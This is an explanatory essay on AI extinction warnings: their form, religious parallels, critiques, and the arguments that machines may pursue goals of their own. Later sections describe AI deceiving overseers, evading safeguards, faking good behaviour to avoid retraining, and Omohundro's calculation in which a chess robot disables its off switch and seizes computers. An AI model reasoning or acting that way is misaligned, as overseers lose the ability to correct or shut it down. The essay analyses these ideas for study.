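# Doomsday Projections About Artificial Intelligence: What They Assume and How They Shape Trust

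## What counts as a doomsday projection, and what trust means here

A doomsday projection about artificial intelligence (AI) is a public claim that AI may cause human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. People make such claims as stories, warnings and percentages. Mathematicians were writing in the 1960s about machines that escape human control, but for decades the idea stayed mostly among specialists and novelists. Since 2023 the heads of leading AI companies have publicly endorsed it, and some legislators have taken it up. Other researchers consider the projections speculative and want attention to go to the damage AI does now. Very few people can check the underlying arguments themselves, so the dispute is also about trust, which here means whom to believe and whether to rely on AI systems and the companies that build them.

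### A specimen of 22 words

The best-known example is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

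Doomsday projections tend to combine five parts: a cause, an outcome, a likelihood, a time and a demand. In the Statement, only the outcome, extinction, is exact. It names "AI" as the cause without specifying whether the AI acts by itself or somebody uses it. It describes the likelihood only as a "risk", which could mean one chance in a thousand or one in two. It gives no date. Its demand sets a level of priority by comparison with other risks, but doesn't specify what anyone should do, such as pass a law, sign a treaty or do more research.

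These gaps probably made the sentence easier to sign. In 2015 Bengio suggested that AI research might one day hit "a kind of wall" of growing complexity, and *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quoted his remark among the early objections to the idea of runaway machine intelligence. A scientist could keep that doubt and still sign the Statement, because it doesn't depend on machine intelligence running away.

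The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) changed the wording almost immediately. Its headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", compares the risks themselves, while the signatories had compared their priority. A reader could accept the signatories' comparison and still reject the headline's.

The Center wrote in a preamble that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to "open up discussion". In its announcement on the web forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, it said it hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming eccentric.

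### Basic terms

Superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, and may do so with great skill.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition in *Existential Risk* concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life" and its potential for desirable development. Read literally, that definition might not count the replacement of humanity by flourishing machines as a catastrophe. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to". One open question is whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected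 value, meaning how good the future is on average across the ways it might go. A permanent worldwide tyranny could qualify as an existential catastrophe while billions of people go on living, so an estimate of existential risk is not the same as an estimate of extinction risk.

Present harms are damage that AI already does or is about to do. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) lists biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation as examples. It treats concern about these harms and concern about extinction as two narratives that often compete in public, though a person can hold both. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, expressed both concerns in the 2023 press release, listing misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks alongside the threat to human existence.

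### From Wiener to the warnings of 2026

Each of the following added something to the projections that came before it.

- The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, added speed. A machine may finish acting before anyone understands what it is doing, so people must be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.
- The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, added self-improvement. A machine better than any person at intellectual work would also design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good was no prophet of doom: he thought human survival depended on building such a machine early.
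- Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added a sustained argument that catastrophe is the default outcome, after the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had presented a similar prospect largely as a promise.
- The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of March that year, added a concrete demand: laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
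- The Statement on AI Risk, two months later, added the signatures of the chief executives.
- Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, added certainty. In their view, superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone.
- The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) added a condition for going ahead. Its signatories want a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.
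- In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hinton and others had offered comparable figures for years. The mass audience was new.

Set against the five parts, four of the recent projections look quite different from one another.

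| Projection | Cause | Outcome | Likelihood | Time | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, Future of Life Institute | AI that its creators cannot reliably control | Several, up to loss of control of civilisation | None given | None given | A pause of at least six months |
| Statement, Center for AI Safety | AI, unspecified | Extinction | "Risk" | None given | Global priority |
| Book, Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence built by anything like current methods | Everyone dies | Certain, if anyone builds it | None given | A halt to development |
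| Hubinger, in Axios | AI | Extinction | Above 10% | Within ten years | None in the estimate itself |

### Scenario, forecast, probability and warning

Public debate runs together four kinds of claim that call for different tests.

A scenario is a claim that something could happen. Yudkowsky and Soares include one in their book, a fictional story of how an AI might defeat humanity. A critic can refute a scenario by finding a step that cannot occur. Showing that the story is improbable is a much weaker objection, because a scenario is only a claim of possibility, and adding detail to any story can only lower its probability.

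A forecast is a claim that something will probably happen by a date. For example, Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his timing but barely affects his argument about self-improvement. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers in *AI going rogue?*, hold that nobody can prove or disprove such futures and that readers can only assess their plausibility. This seems too strong for claims with a date. In one of the papers they reviewed, the philosopher Leonard Dung concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and people will be able to check that in 2101.

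Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately combine the two kinds. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they separate "hard calls", such as the course events would take, from "easy calls", such as the ending. They compare this to watching a strong chess program play a human. An onlooker can be sure the program will win without knowing any of the moves in advance. The logic is sound, so flaws in their story do not refute their conclusion, but a vivid story does not support it either. Whether the ending is an easy call depends on their argument about the goals machines would acquire.

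In AI circles, a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is called p(doom). It is hard to prove wrong. Ten years without a catastrophe would not refute Hubinger's estimate of just above 10%, which leaves nearly a 90% chance of that outcome, and after an extinction nobody would be left to check the estimate. Two people who both answer "10%" may also differ in what they count as doom, what period they have in mind, and whether they assume that someone builds superintelligence.

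A warning is a claim meant to prompt action, and it is justified if the action is worth taking, even when the danger is unlikely. Risk assessors commonly multiply the size of a loss by its probability. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction comes to an expected loss of 80 million lives, not counting future generations. People who issue warnings see this as a clear reason to act on small probabilities. But if the loss is large enough, the product stays large even when the probability is poorly supported. Successful warnings are also hard to verify, because a catastrophe that people prevented looks afterwards much like one that was never coming.

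A claim can be made as one kind of statement and heard as another. Bareis and colleagues argue that numbers about the future give their authors an air of objectivity, and that a calculation of how far a measure would reduce the risk carries an implicit instruction to adopt that measure. They studied papers, not readers, so this is an interpretation rather than a measured effect, but the reception of Hubinger's figure fits it fairly well. Axios reported that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The public heard a safety alarm, as airline passengers would if Boeing's head of safety quoted them those odds before take-off. That reading had some basis, since Hubinger had also written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", which is hard to read as a thought experiment.

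### Loss of control and misuse

"Extinction from AI" covers at least two routes to disaster. In one, people use AI to do harm, such as by designing a biological weapon or crippling a power grid. In another, an AI system deceives its overseers, evades its safeguards or resists shutdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks under malicious use, but lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability.

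Projections of misuse assume a capable tool and a person with bad intentions, but nothing about what machines might pursue. Projections of loss of control usually assume machine agency, which is a system's capacity to select and carry out actions towards goals, whether or not it is conscious. The common objection that machines do not want anything is therefore relevant to loss of control but not to misuse.

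The remedies differ too, and can conflict. Restricting who may use a powerful system does little if its own developers cannot control it. Alignment helps with control, but a system that follows its user's intentions will also help a user who intends a massacre, unless the developers' intentions take precedence.

Some cases fit neither description neatly. Wiener imagined a learning machine that directs a nuclear war after training on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". People would cause this harm by letting the machine decide and training it on the wrong rules, though nobody is malicious and the machine does not rebel.

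### Trust in whom, and trustworthiness

Trust in AI systems is willingness to rely on the technology itself. Institutional trust is confidence in the companies that build AI or in the governments that regulate it. Companies and governments need separate treatment because a person who doubts the companies may look to government for protection, or may doubt both. Trust in the experts who warn about AI depends on judgements of both their competence and their sincerity. Someone might rely on a chatbot to summarise a contract, suspect that its maker would never delay a profitable product, and think the scientists who warn about that maker are honest but wrong.

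Trust is a person's attitude toward something they rely on, while trustworthiness is whether that thing or institution merits the reliance. People can trust something that doesn't merit it or distrust something that does, so a fall in trust is not in itself a loss. If a company has been careless, a public that trusts it less has a more accurate picture of it. "Pause Giant AI Experiments" draws on the same distinction. It says that powerful systems should wait until people are confident the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that this confidence "must be well justified" and grow with the size of a system's potential effects. It also calls for safety protocols audited by independent outside experts. Surveys can measure how much people trust a company, but tests, audits and a track record are needed to judge whether it merits that trust.

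A single warning can push these attitudes in opposite directions. Along with his estimate, Hubinger said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. A listener who takes this as candour may trust Hubinger more and Anthropic's competence less. Axios reported that many people instead saw it as a communications blunder, or as calculated fear marketing shortly before a share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion. People who see it as marketing trust the speaker less, but may well believe more in the product's power, since only a very capable system could threaten humanity. We cannot tell from the words alone which reading is right. Bareis and colleagues advise readers to ask whether people who draw attention to AI have a personal, financial or political interest in doing so. That is a reasonable check on sincerity, though a financial interest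 does not make a claim about danger false.

Trust in governments matters because many warnings end with a demand that only governments can enforce. The pause letter says that decisions of this size "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and asks governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories do not stop quickly on their own. This remedy combines low trust in developers with a fair amount of trust in governments. A reader who is convinced of the danger by the letter but expects nothing from governments has little reason to think the moratorium would work.

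## The apocalyptic form of the projections

Before AI researchers began signing warnings about extinction, popular writers on AI described the end of the human era as good news. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, named this writing "Apocalyptic AI" because it follows the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Today's doomsday projections keep part of that pattern, and some critics treat the resemblance as a reason to disbelieve them.

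### Moravec, Kurzweil and the older apocalypses

*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies to live in there. In texts such as 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch and the Book of Revelation, God will soon bring about these changes according to a settled plan. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) finds the same elements in the popular science books of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil.

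Both writers see the body as the source of alienation. People learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death. This complaint rests on the philosophical premise that a mind can do without a living body.

In these projections, the new world comes from computing. Moravec extrapolated from Moore's law, the observation that chips improve exponentially, to predict machines far more intelligent than humans. Kurzweil treated Moore's law as one case of a "Law of Accelerating Returns", under which orderly systems such as human culture grow exponentially. Both expected a Singularity, when machine intelligence very rapidly surpasses ours, after which thinking machines spread through the universe. Moravec called the result a "Mind Fire". Geraci and Robinson (2019) argue in *Introduction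 to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that even the order of events has a precedent in Christian tradition, where Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem. In Moravec's books, people first enjoy a "comfortable tribalism" supported by machines, and biological life gives way only later.

People enter this world by uploading, which means copying a mind from a brain into a machine. After that, Kurzweil wrote, "a virtual body will do just fine". He and Moravec locate a person's identity in a neural pattern, so they think an accurate enough simulation of a dead person would be as good as the original. Their projections therefore include a resurrection too. Other writers in the group differ on the details, such as Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

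Evolution takes the role that God has in the older texts, and the authors present the outcome as both inevitable and good. Geraci argues that the religious themes give the books cultural authority, although almost all the authors reject the God of the Bible. He contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, so machines could have a place in religious life without people leaving their bodies. A single contrasting country is weak evidence that religion shapes what people expect of machines, and Geraci says the Japanese case needs much more data.

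### From promise to threat

The table sets the older patterns beside the projection of Yudkowsky and Soares.

| | Early Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies limit minds, then die | Companies are racing to build something they cannot control |
| What brings the change | God, by a settled plan | Evolution and exponential technology | Superintelligence, if anyone builds it |
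| What becomes of people | The righteous receive glorified bodies | They live on as software | Everyone dies |
| What the listener should do | Await it faithfully | Welcome it and help build it | Stop it |

The last column still has the sudden break but not the redemption. Most of the alienation is gone too, since Moravec wanted to escape ordinary human life, while Yudkowsky and Soares want to save it from the machines. The catastrophe they predict is also conditional and can be prevented, unlike an ancient apocalypse.

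These differences are a problem for *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), which fits AI to a six-stage religious sequence: a soiled world, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. To fill all six stages, Thelot has to combine the views of people who disagree. The imperfect body and the final utopia come mostly from the optimists, and the extinction comes from the pessimists. Thelot also describes the cataclysm as inevitable and necessary for paradise, but people who campaign to prevent superintelligence believe neither claim.

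The people building AI still promise redemption. Salon (2023) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people across a wide range of tasks: "We can cure all diseases." Altman had signed the Statement on AI Risk that same year. Some people who warn of doom also think paradise is possible under certain conditions. Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) describes Yudkowsky's position as extermination by default, but a permanent utopia if alignment succeeds completely on the first try.

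*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, has two endings. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* describes it as a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and then either kills everyone or doesn't, depending on government policy. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reads both the scenario and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares as claiming that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. This overstates both, because AI doesn't kill everyone in one of the scenario's endings, and Yudkowsky deliberately avoids giving dates.

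Other projections do not involve a sudden break. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, cites work on "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose control through many small steps, and on the difference between "decisive" and "accumulative" existential risks. A slow loss of influence has little in common with the Book of Revelation, so the religious comparison fits some projections much better than others.

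The anthropologist Beth Singler argues, in Geraci and Robinson's summary, that anxiety is at the root of both existential hope and existential despair about AI. This would explain how the same form can carry both promise and threat. Her example of hope is a conference of transhumanists, people who want to overcome human limits through technology. The speakers looked forward to an end to suffering, and so began from distress at the world as it is. Her example of despair is the forum LessWrong, where some members were badly frightened by the idea of a future AI that punishes anyone who failed to help create it. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest why the same circles produce both moods, and why someone might move from one to the other without changing many beliefs about the technology.

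The word "apocalypse" has changed meaning in a similar way. It comes from a Greek verb meaning to uncover, which Plato used to describe a patient undressing for a doctor. New Testament authors used the noun for the revelation of God's plan, which included salvation for the faithful. Two researchers writing in The Conversation note that the secular sense rarely includes any redemption, so an apocalypse is now something to avoid rather than await. They cite the cultural historian Eva Horn, who speaks of an apocalypse without God.

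The same researchers searched three large American newspapers from 1980 to 2023 for "apocalypse" and "apocalyptic". After removing articles about religion and entertainment, they had 9,380 that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. Almost none mentioned AI until 2015, but in 2023 more mentioned AI than nuclear war for the first time. The count measures journalists' word use, so an article that mocks the idea of an AI apocalypse counts as much as one that endorses it. The religious sense of apocalypse also persists. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 39% of American respondents believed they were living in the end times.

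### Four devices and what they do to a reader

Olaf Stapledon introduced his 1930 novel *Last and First Men*, in which war destroys Europe, with the hope that the League of Nations would prevail "before it is too late". In 2023 the pause letter called on AI laboratories to "immediately pause". Both phrases imply that the chance to act will soon be gone. Someone who is unsure can normally wait for better evidence, but under such a deadline waiting is also a decision, and possibly the worst one. People who promote AI use short timelines too. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of AGI "hovering just over the horizon" skews debates about how the technology affects society.

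Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests a sudden break that leaves no time to react. Such a break would also make experience a weaker guide, because if the dangerous machine is unlike every machine before it, the good behaviour of earlier ones is little comfort. This may be correct, but it means that reassuring evidence does little to weaken the projection.

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows for no survivors, however careful the builder. That makes it bleaker than Revelation, where the faithful live. Clement Attlee, the future British prime minister, made an almost as sweeping prediction in a 1932 parliamentary debate, when he said that unless nations restrained air warfare, "civilisation will be wiped out".

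The last device is a small group who see the danger coming. T. A. Rickard, a writer on mining, warned in 1932 that modern weapons might destroy civilisation, and likened the lesson of history to "Daniel before Belshazzar". Daniel is the biblical prophet who could read the writing on the wall when the king's wise men could not. When Hubinger wrote "we really do earnestly believe", the "we" similarly set people who know the technology from inside apart from a public that doesn't. A reader who cannot check the argument has to decide whether to trust the group. People in such stories usually ignore the prophet, which also provides a ready explanation for disbelief.

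All four devices also appear in warnings that are plainly justified. A volcanologist who tells a village to leave tonight, because the mountain will erupt without further notice and kill everyone who stays, uses all four. The devices can make a weak case feel urgent, but finding them in a text does not show that the case is weak.

### The genealogical critique

Some critics go beyond resemblance and trace a line of descent. Gebru and Torres, an AI ethicist and a philosopher, argue in a 2024 paper that the ideals behind the push for AGI grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements:

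- Transhumanism aims to enhance human beings through technology.
- Extropianism and cosmism, which are close to synonyms, look forward to settling space and creating posthuman minds.
- Singularitarianism expects superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Rationalism is the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning.
- Effective altruism uses evidence to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism treats effects on the far future as among the most important considerations in ethics.

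In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, Jaiswal (2025) describes how they build their case from the writings of leading figures, histories of eugenics and reporting on funding. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other movements share ideas, members or donors with it. Gebru and Torres also point to discriminatory statements by prominent figures and to a preoccupation with IQ that goes back to the early eugenicists. Syed Mustafa Ali had earlier criticised Geraci's work for leaving out race and colonialism, and Gebru and Torres put that history at the centre of their account.

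On this view, utopia and apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin". The same circles believe that aligned AGI would solve every problem and that misaligned AGI would bring doom, and both beliefs make AGI the most important thing to work on. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes Torres's advice to "look under the hood" when someone talks about existential risk from AGI.

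*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan's reply and the most detailed one, grants that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to use the label as if anyone who accepts one of the ideas it covers accepts them all. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is factual, since someone who expects AI to threaten extinction within 30 years will make it a priority, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change.

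Brennan seems right about that. A person who thinks AI may kill everyone alive within a few decades can find this alarming without a theory about trillions of future people. The genealogy also fits Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's projections closely but Wiener's less well, because he was worrying about losing control of machines in 1960, before most of the seven movements existed. Gebru and Torres's most practical argument is a good one regardless of where the idea of AGI came from. They say that nobody can design adequate safety tests for a system meant to do everything, so developers should build systems for defined tasks.

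In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical overview of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) covers a wider range of influences, including science fiction, religious longing and commercial interest. Grba argues that science fiction inspires engineers but can also entrench ideas whether or not they are valid. Moravec's career fits this account, since he drew on Arthur C. Clarke and first published his argument in 1978 in *Analog*, a science fiction magazine.

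Novelists then changed the ideas they borrowed. Moravec had predicted that "antisocial software would sell poorly". Geraci notes that Charles Stross instead wrote about selfish, domineering machines after the Singularity, because in fiction such ideas have to drive a plot. Fiction may therefore have helped turn Moravec's promise into a threat, though stories of robot uprisings date back at least to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920.

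Scholars who work on AI tend to share Grba's unease about the stories told about it. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 of them for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. The interviewees thought the dominant stories swing between threat and naive faith in technical solutions, and they blamed the media, science fiction writers and large technology companies. The study records their views of AI stories and did not sample the stories themselves.

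Grba also proposes testing stories about superintelligence by replacing the word with "magic", "miracle" or "deity". In many of them, the meaning doesn't change. This is a fair objection to some of the vaguer promises. It works less well against an argument that particular training methods produce systems with unintended goals, because a claim about training methods would make no sense if applied to a deity. Grba's other main objection is that superintelligence would be a unique event, so no historical precedent can calibrate predictions about it. If so, the objection also applies to confident predictions that superintelligence will be safe.

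### From form to falsehood

In a 2018 essay for CenSAMM, an English centre that studies apocalyptic movements, Geraci asked why anyone should believe the latest promises when "no apocalyptic vision of the future has yet come true". He was writing about immortality in robot bodies, but others make the same argument about warnings of extinction. Thelot concludes from the religious parallels that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

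An argument that rests only on the warnings' descent from religious stories commits the genetic fallacy, because it judges a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. Nuclear and climate warnings have the same form. Landau-Taylor, who thinks the public has an appetite for technological apocalypses, traces a series of them from the air-war fears that followed the First World War through nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming to AI. He says the most extreme versions were wrong. But bombers did burn cities in the Second World War, and he accepts that several degrees of warming would cause real disruption. A reader in 1932 who dismissed Attlee because he sounded like a prophet would have missed a real danger. Landau-Taylor himself says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

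*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records another version of the argument. One speaker compares doom discourse to a new religion because, the speaker says, it makes up mechanisms without evidence. A lack of evidence would undermine the projections whether or not they resemble a religion, and the resemblance alone would not undermine them.

Geraci's argument is stronger as an appeal to track record. People who have predicted the end of the world have always been wrong so far, which is some reason to doubt the next prediction. How strong a reason depends on which predictions belong in the comparison, a question raised by a commenter on the forum post *The AI Messiah*. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates that proved wrong, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam. A failed prediction of the Last Judgement is little evidence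 against a claim based on how engineers train software. Some people make the comparison even broader. In *The Doomers Were Right*, algon33 says that the AI scientist Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to past fears about coffee.

The technological cases are a better comparison, but the predictions failed for different reasons. Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and improvements in food production proved him wrong. Smog and acid rain receded in rich countries after governments required industry to clean up, so people dealt with at least some of the dangers on record. Any people who look back over past predictions of human extinction will find that all of them failed, however dangerous their history has been, because otherwise they wouldn't be alive to look. Since famines and collapses leave survivors, the record is more informative about them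 than about extinction.

Geraci concedes that Moravec and Kurzweil have better evidence than a visionary, because technological progress is measurable. He objects that exponential growth cannot continue forever and that the step from current products to godlike machines is enormous. Because this objection rests on evidence, it can become outdated. In 2018, his example of a current product was Google's tool for suggesting short email replies. By 2026 Thelot, who discounts the warnings, was describing AI systems as roughly as smart as people with doctorates. This progress supports Moravec's forecast of machine intelligence more than his forecast of uploaded minds.

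The comparison with older apocalypses is more useful for deciding how much weight to give people's belief in an AI catastrophe than for deciding whether the catastrophe will happen. If people find a story of imminent catastrophe convincing partly because its shape is familiar, the number of believers is weaker evidence than it seems, and a long list of signatures should count for less unless the signatories reached their views independently. The same caution applies to people drawn to the story of a technological paradise.

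Past cases also suggest checking the step from the claim that a catastrophe is possible in principle to the claim that it is coming soon, a leap that Landau-Taylor finds unjustified in each of them. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with Ehrlich, who maintained that he had only got the dates wrong, and asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit to an error. That is a good question for anyone who names a decade, but Yudkowsky and Soares name none, so their projection depends entirely on their argument about what a superintelligent machine would try to do.

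## The assumption that machines will pursue goals of their own

Most projections of loss of control depend on a single argument about machine agency. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, published an early systematic version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Bostrom gave it a more careful philosophical form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and Yudkowsky and Soares adapted it to systems that companies train instead of programming by hand. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

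1. Capable AI systems will act towards goals.
2. Training does not reliably fix which goals those are.
3. Most goals favour staying in operation and gaining resources.
4. The capability of AI systems may grow faster than people's ability to oversee them.
5. So people may lose control of AI systems.

The conclusion is only that this may happen. Yudkowsky and Soares think it will, because they believe training is nearly certain to fail and expect no second attempt. Losing control of a machine does not by itself kill anyone, so they also argue from the premise about resources that a system that keeps gathering energy and raw materials will sooner or later use up things people need to live.

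### Why a machine might have the wrong goals

In this argument, having a goal means only reliably choosing actions that lead to some outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a chess program behaves as though it wants to protect its queen, and that assuming so usually predicts its moves correctly, whether or not the program feels anything. They expect training to strengthen this behavior, because training reinforces whatever succeeds, and a system that works around obstacles completes more hard tasks than one that gives up. Companies also have a commercial reason to build such systems, because customers will pay more for a system that does a job than for one that explains how to do it.

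A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that the goals will last. A system may pursue a goal persistently during a task and have none once it ends. The argument therefore holds only if goals carry over between tasks, or if tasks are so long and open-ended that goals don't need to carry over.

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. If he is right, greater intelligence alone will not make a machine kind. But the thesis is about which goals are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce.

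Yudkowsky and Soares try to close that gap by looking at how developers make modern systems. Developers don't write in the goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce the same scores. The main analogy is natural selection, which favoured ancestors who passed on their genes. A taste for sugar helped them do so, but their descendants invented sucralose, and people now pursue sweetness without the energy that made the taste useful.

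One weakness of the analogy with evolution is that developers, unlike natural selection, can plan ahead, test a system, look inside it to some extent, retrain it, and reward honesty or obedience directly. This should bring the system's goals much closer to what they intend. But testing mostly reveals behaviour, and during training, a system that behaves well in order to avoid retraining would look just like one that behaves well without that motive. How reassuring these advantages are depends mainly on whether developers can tell the two systems apart.

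### Instrumental convergence and the off switch

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will have the same intermediate ones. Bostrom lists five: preserving themselves, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own thinking, improving their technology, and acquiring resources. Omohundro called similar tendencies "drives", meaning that they will appear unless designers counteract them.

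Omohundro's example of a harmless goal is playing chess. Suppose a robot plays one game a day, wins 60% of the time, and chooses whatever plan gives the most expected wins over the next 100 days. There is a 20% chance that its owner will get bored and switch it off for good after day 50. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it will average 60 wins if it stays on and 30 if it is switched off, for an overall average of 54. If it spends two days disabling the switch, it will miss two games but average 58.8 wins from the other 98, so it will choose to disable the switch.

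This calculation favors staying on only because a robot that is off wins no games. It includes no fear of death or dislike of the owner. The same reasoning applies to resources. If extra computing power would raise the robot's success rate from 60% to 70%, getting it would mean ten more wins in every hundred games, and nothing in the goal counts against taking the computers from somebody else.

But this result depends on the details. The robot would do better to leave the switch alone if disabling it took more than ten days, or if the owner would notice the attempt and switch the robot off at once. A robot that only has to win today's game gains nothing from running on day 50, and one that counts only the wins its owner still wants has no reason to prevent her from stopping it. So self-preservation follows from a long-term goal combined with an opportunity to interfere and a low chance of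 getting caught.

This matters for the third premise, which is about "most" goals. Perhaps most possible goals favour self-preservation, but developers do not pick goals at random. A company that trains a system to do a job, report back and stop is aiming for one of the exceptions. The thesis is therefore alarming only to someone who already doubts that training can produce such a goal. For that person it is very alarming, because it implies that almost any mistaken goal would favour self-preservation.

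### Competition as the source of the danger

Hendrycks reached a similar conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) without assuming that machines reason about off switches. Natural selection requires only that things vary, that later ones inherit features from earlier ones, and that some features spread better than others. AI systems meet all three conditions. Many developers produce many versions and copy from earlier and rival systems, and people keep the versions that win customers or battles.

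Hendrycks expects competition between firms to favour AI systems that are selfish in the way biologists call genes selfish, meaning that their behaviour helps them spread at others' expense. A firm that gives its AI more authority and checks it less may undercut a cautious competitor, which then has to do the same or go out of business. After many rounds of this, the systems still in use would be good at gaining influence and hard to remove.

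On this account, solving alignment would not be enough. Even if every developer could set a system's goals exactly, competition would reward those who chose ruthless goals. A solution would also need agreements or laws that change what competition rewards.

One objection to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument is that people do the selecting. Dog breeders, for example, used selection to produce animals far friendlier to humans than wolves are. If buyers want obedient systems, the market will favour obedience. Hendrycks's argument still holds where buyers cannot tell a safe system from one that only seems safe, where the damage falls on someone else, or where the buyer is an army that values an advantage over caution. These conditions hold only in some industries, so the argument is more convincing for weapons than for office software.

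### Which versions need consciousness

In many popular stories, a machine turns dangerous when it becomes self-aware. In the *Terminator* films, the military computer Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war when its operators try to shut it down. The idea appears in academic writing too. Among the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed, one author stipulates that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality, and another divides the future into periods before and after machines acquire self-consciousness.

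| Version | What makes the system dangerous | Does it need consciousness? | Does it need machine agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares | Skilful pursuit of goals that nobody chose | No | Yes, including planning |
| Hendrycks | Competition that favours systems good at spreading | No | Yes, but selection can take the place of planning |
| Awakening stories | Awareness, followed by a wish to survive or rule | Yes | Yes |

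The objection that computers have no inner life therefore defeats only the stories in which a machine becomes conscious. It would apply to the other projections only if long-range planning required awareness or, as some philosophers argue, a living body. Consciousness matters more to the question of whether AI systems could suffer.

People who make the stronger arguments are partly to blame for the confusion, because they use words like "drive", "want" and "will", which suggest feelings. In a warning about extinction, these words can easily make a reader picture a resentful machine. Yudkowsky and Soares say they mean only behaviour, but the language still makes the argument easier to dismiss, as well as easier to understand.

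### A review of 81 papers

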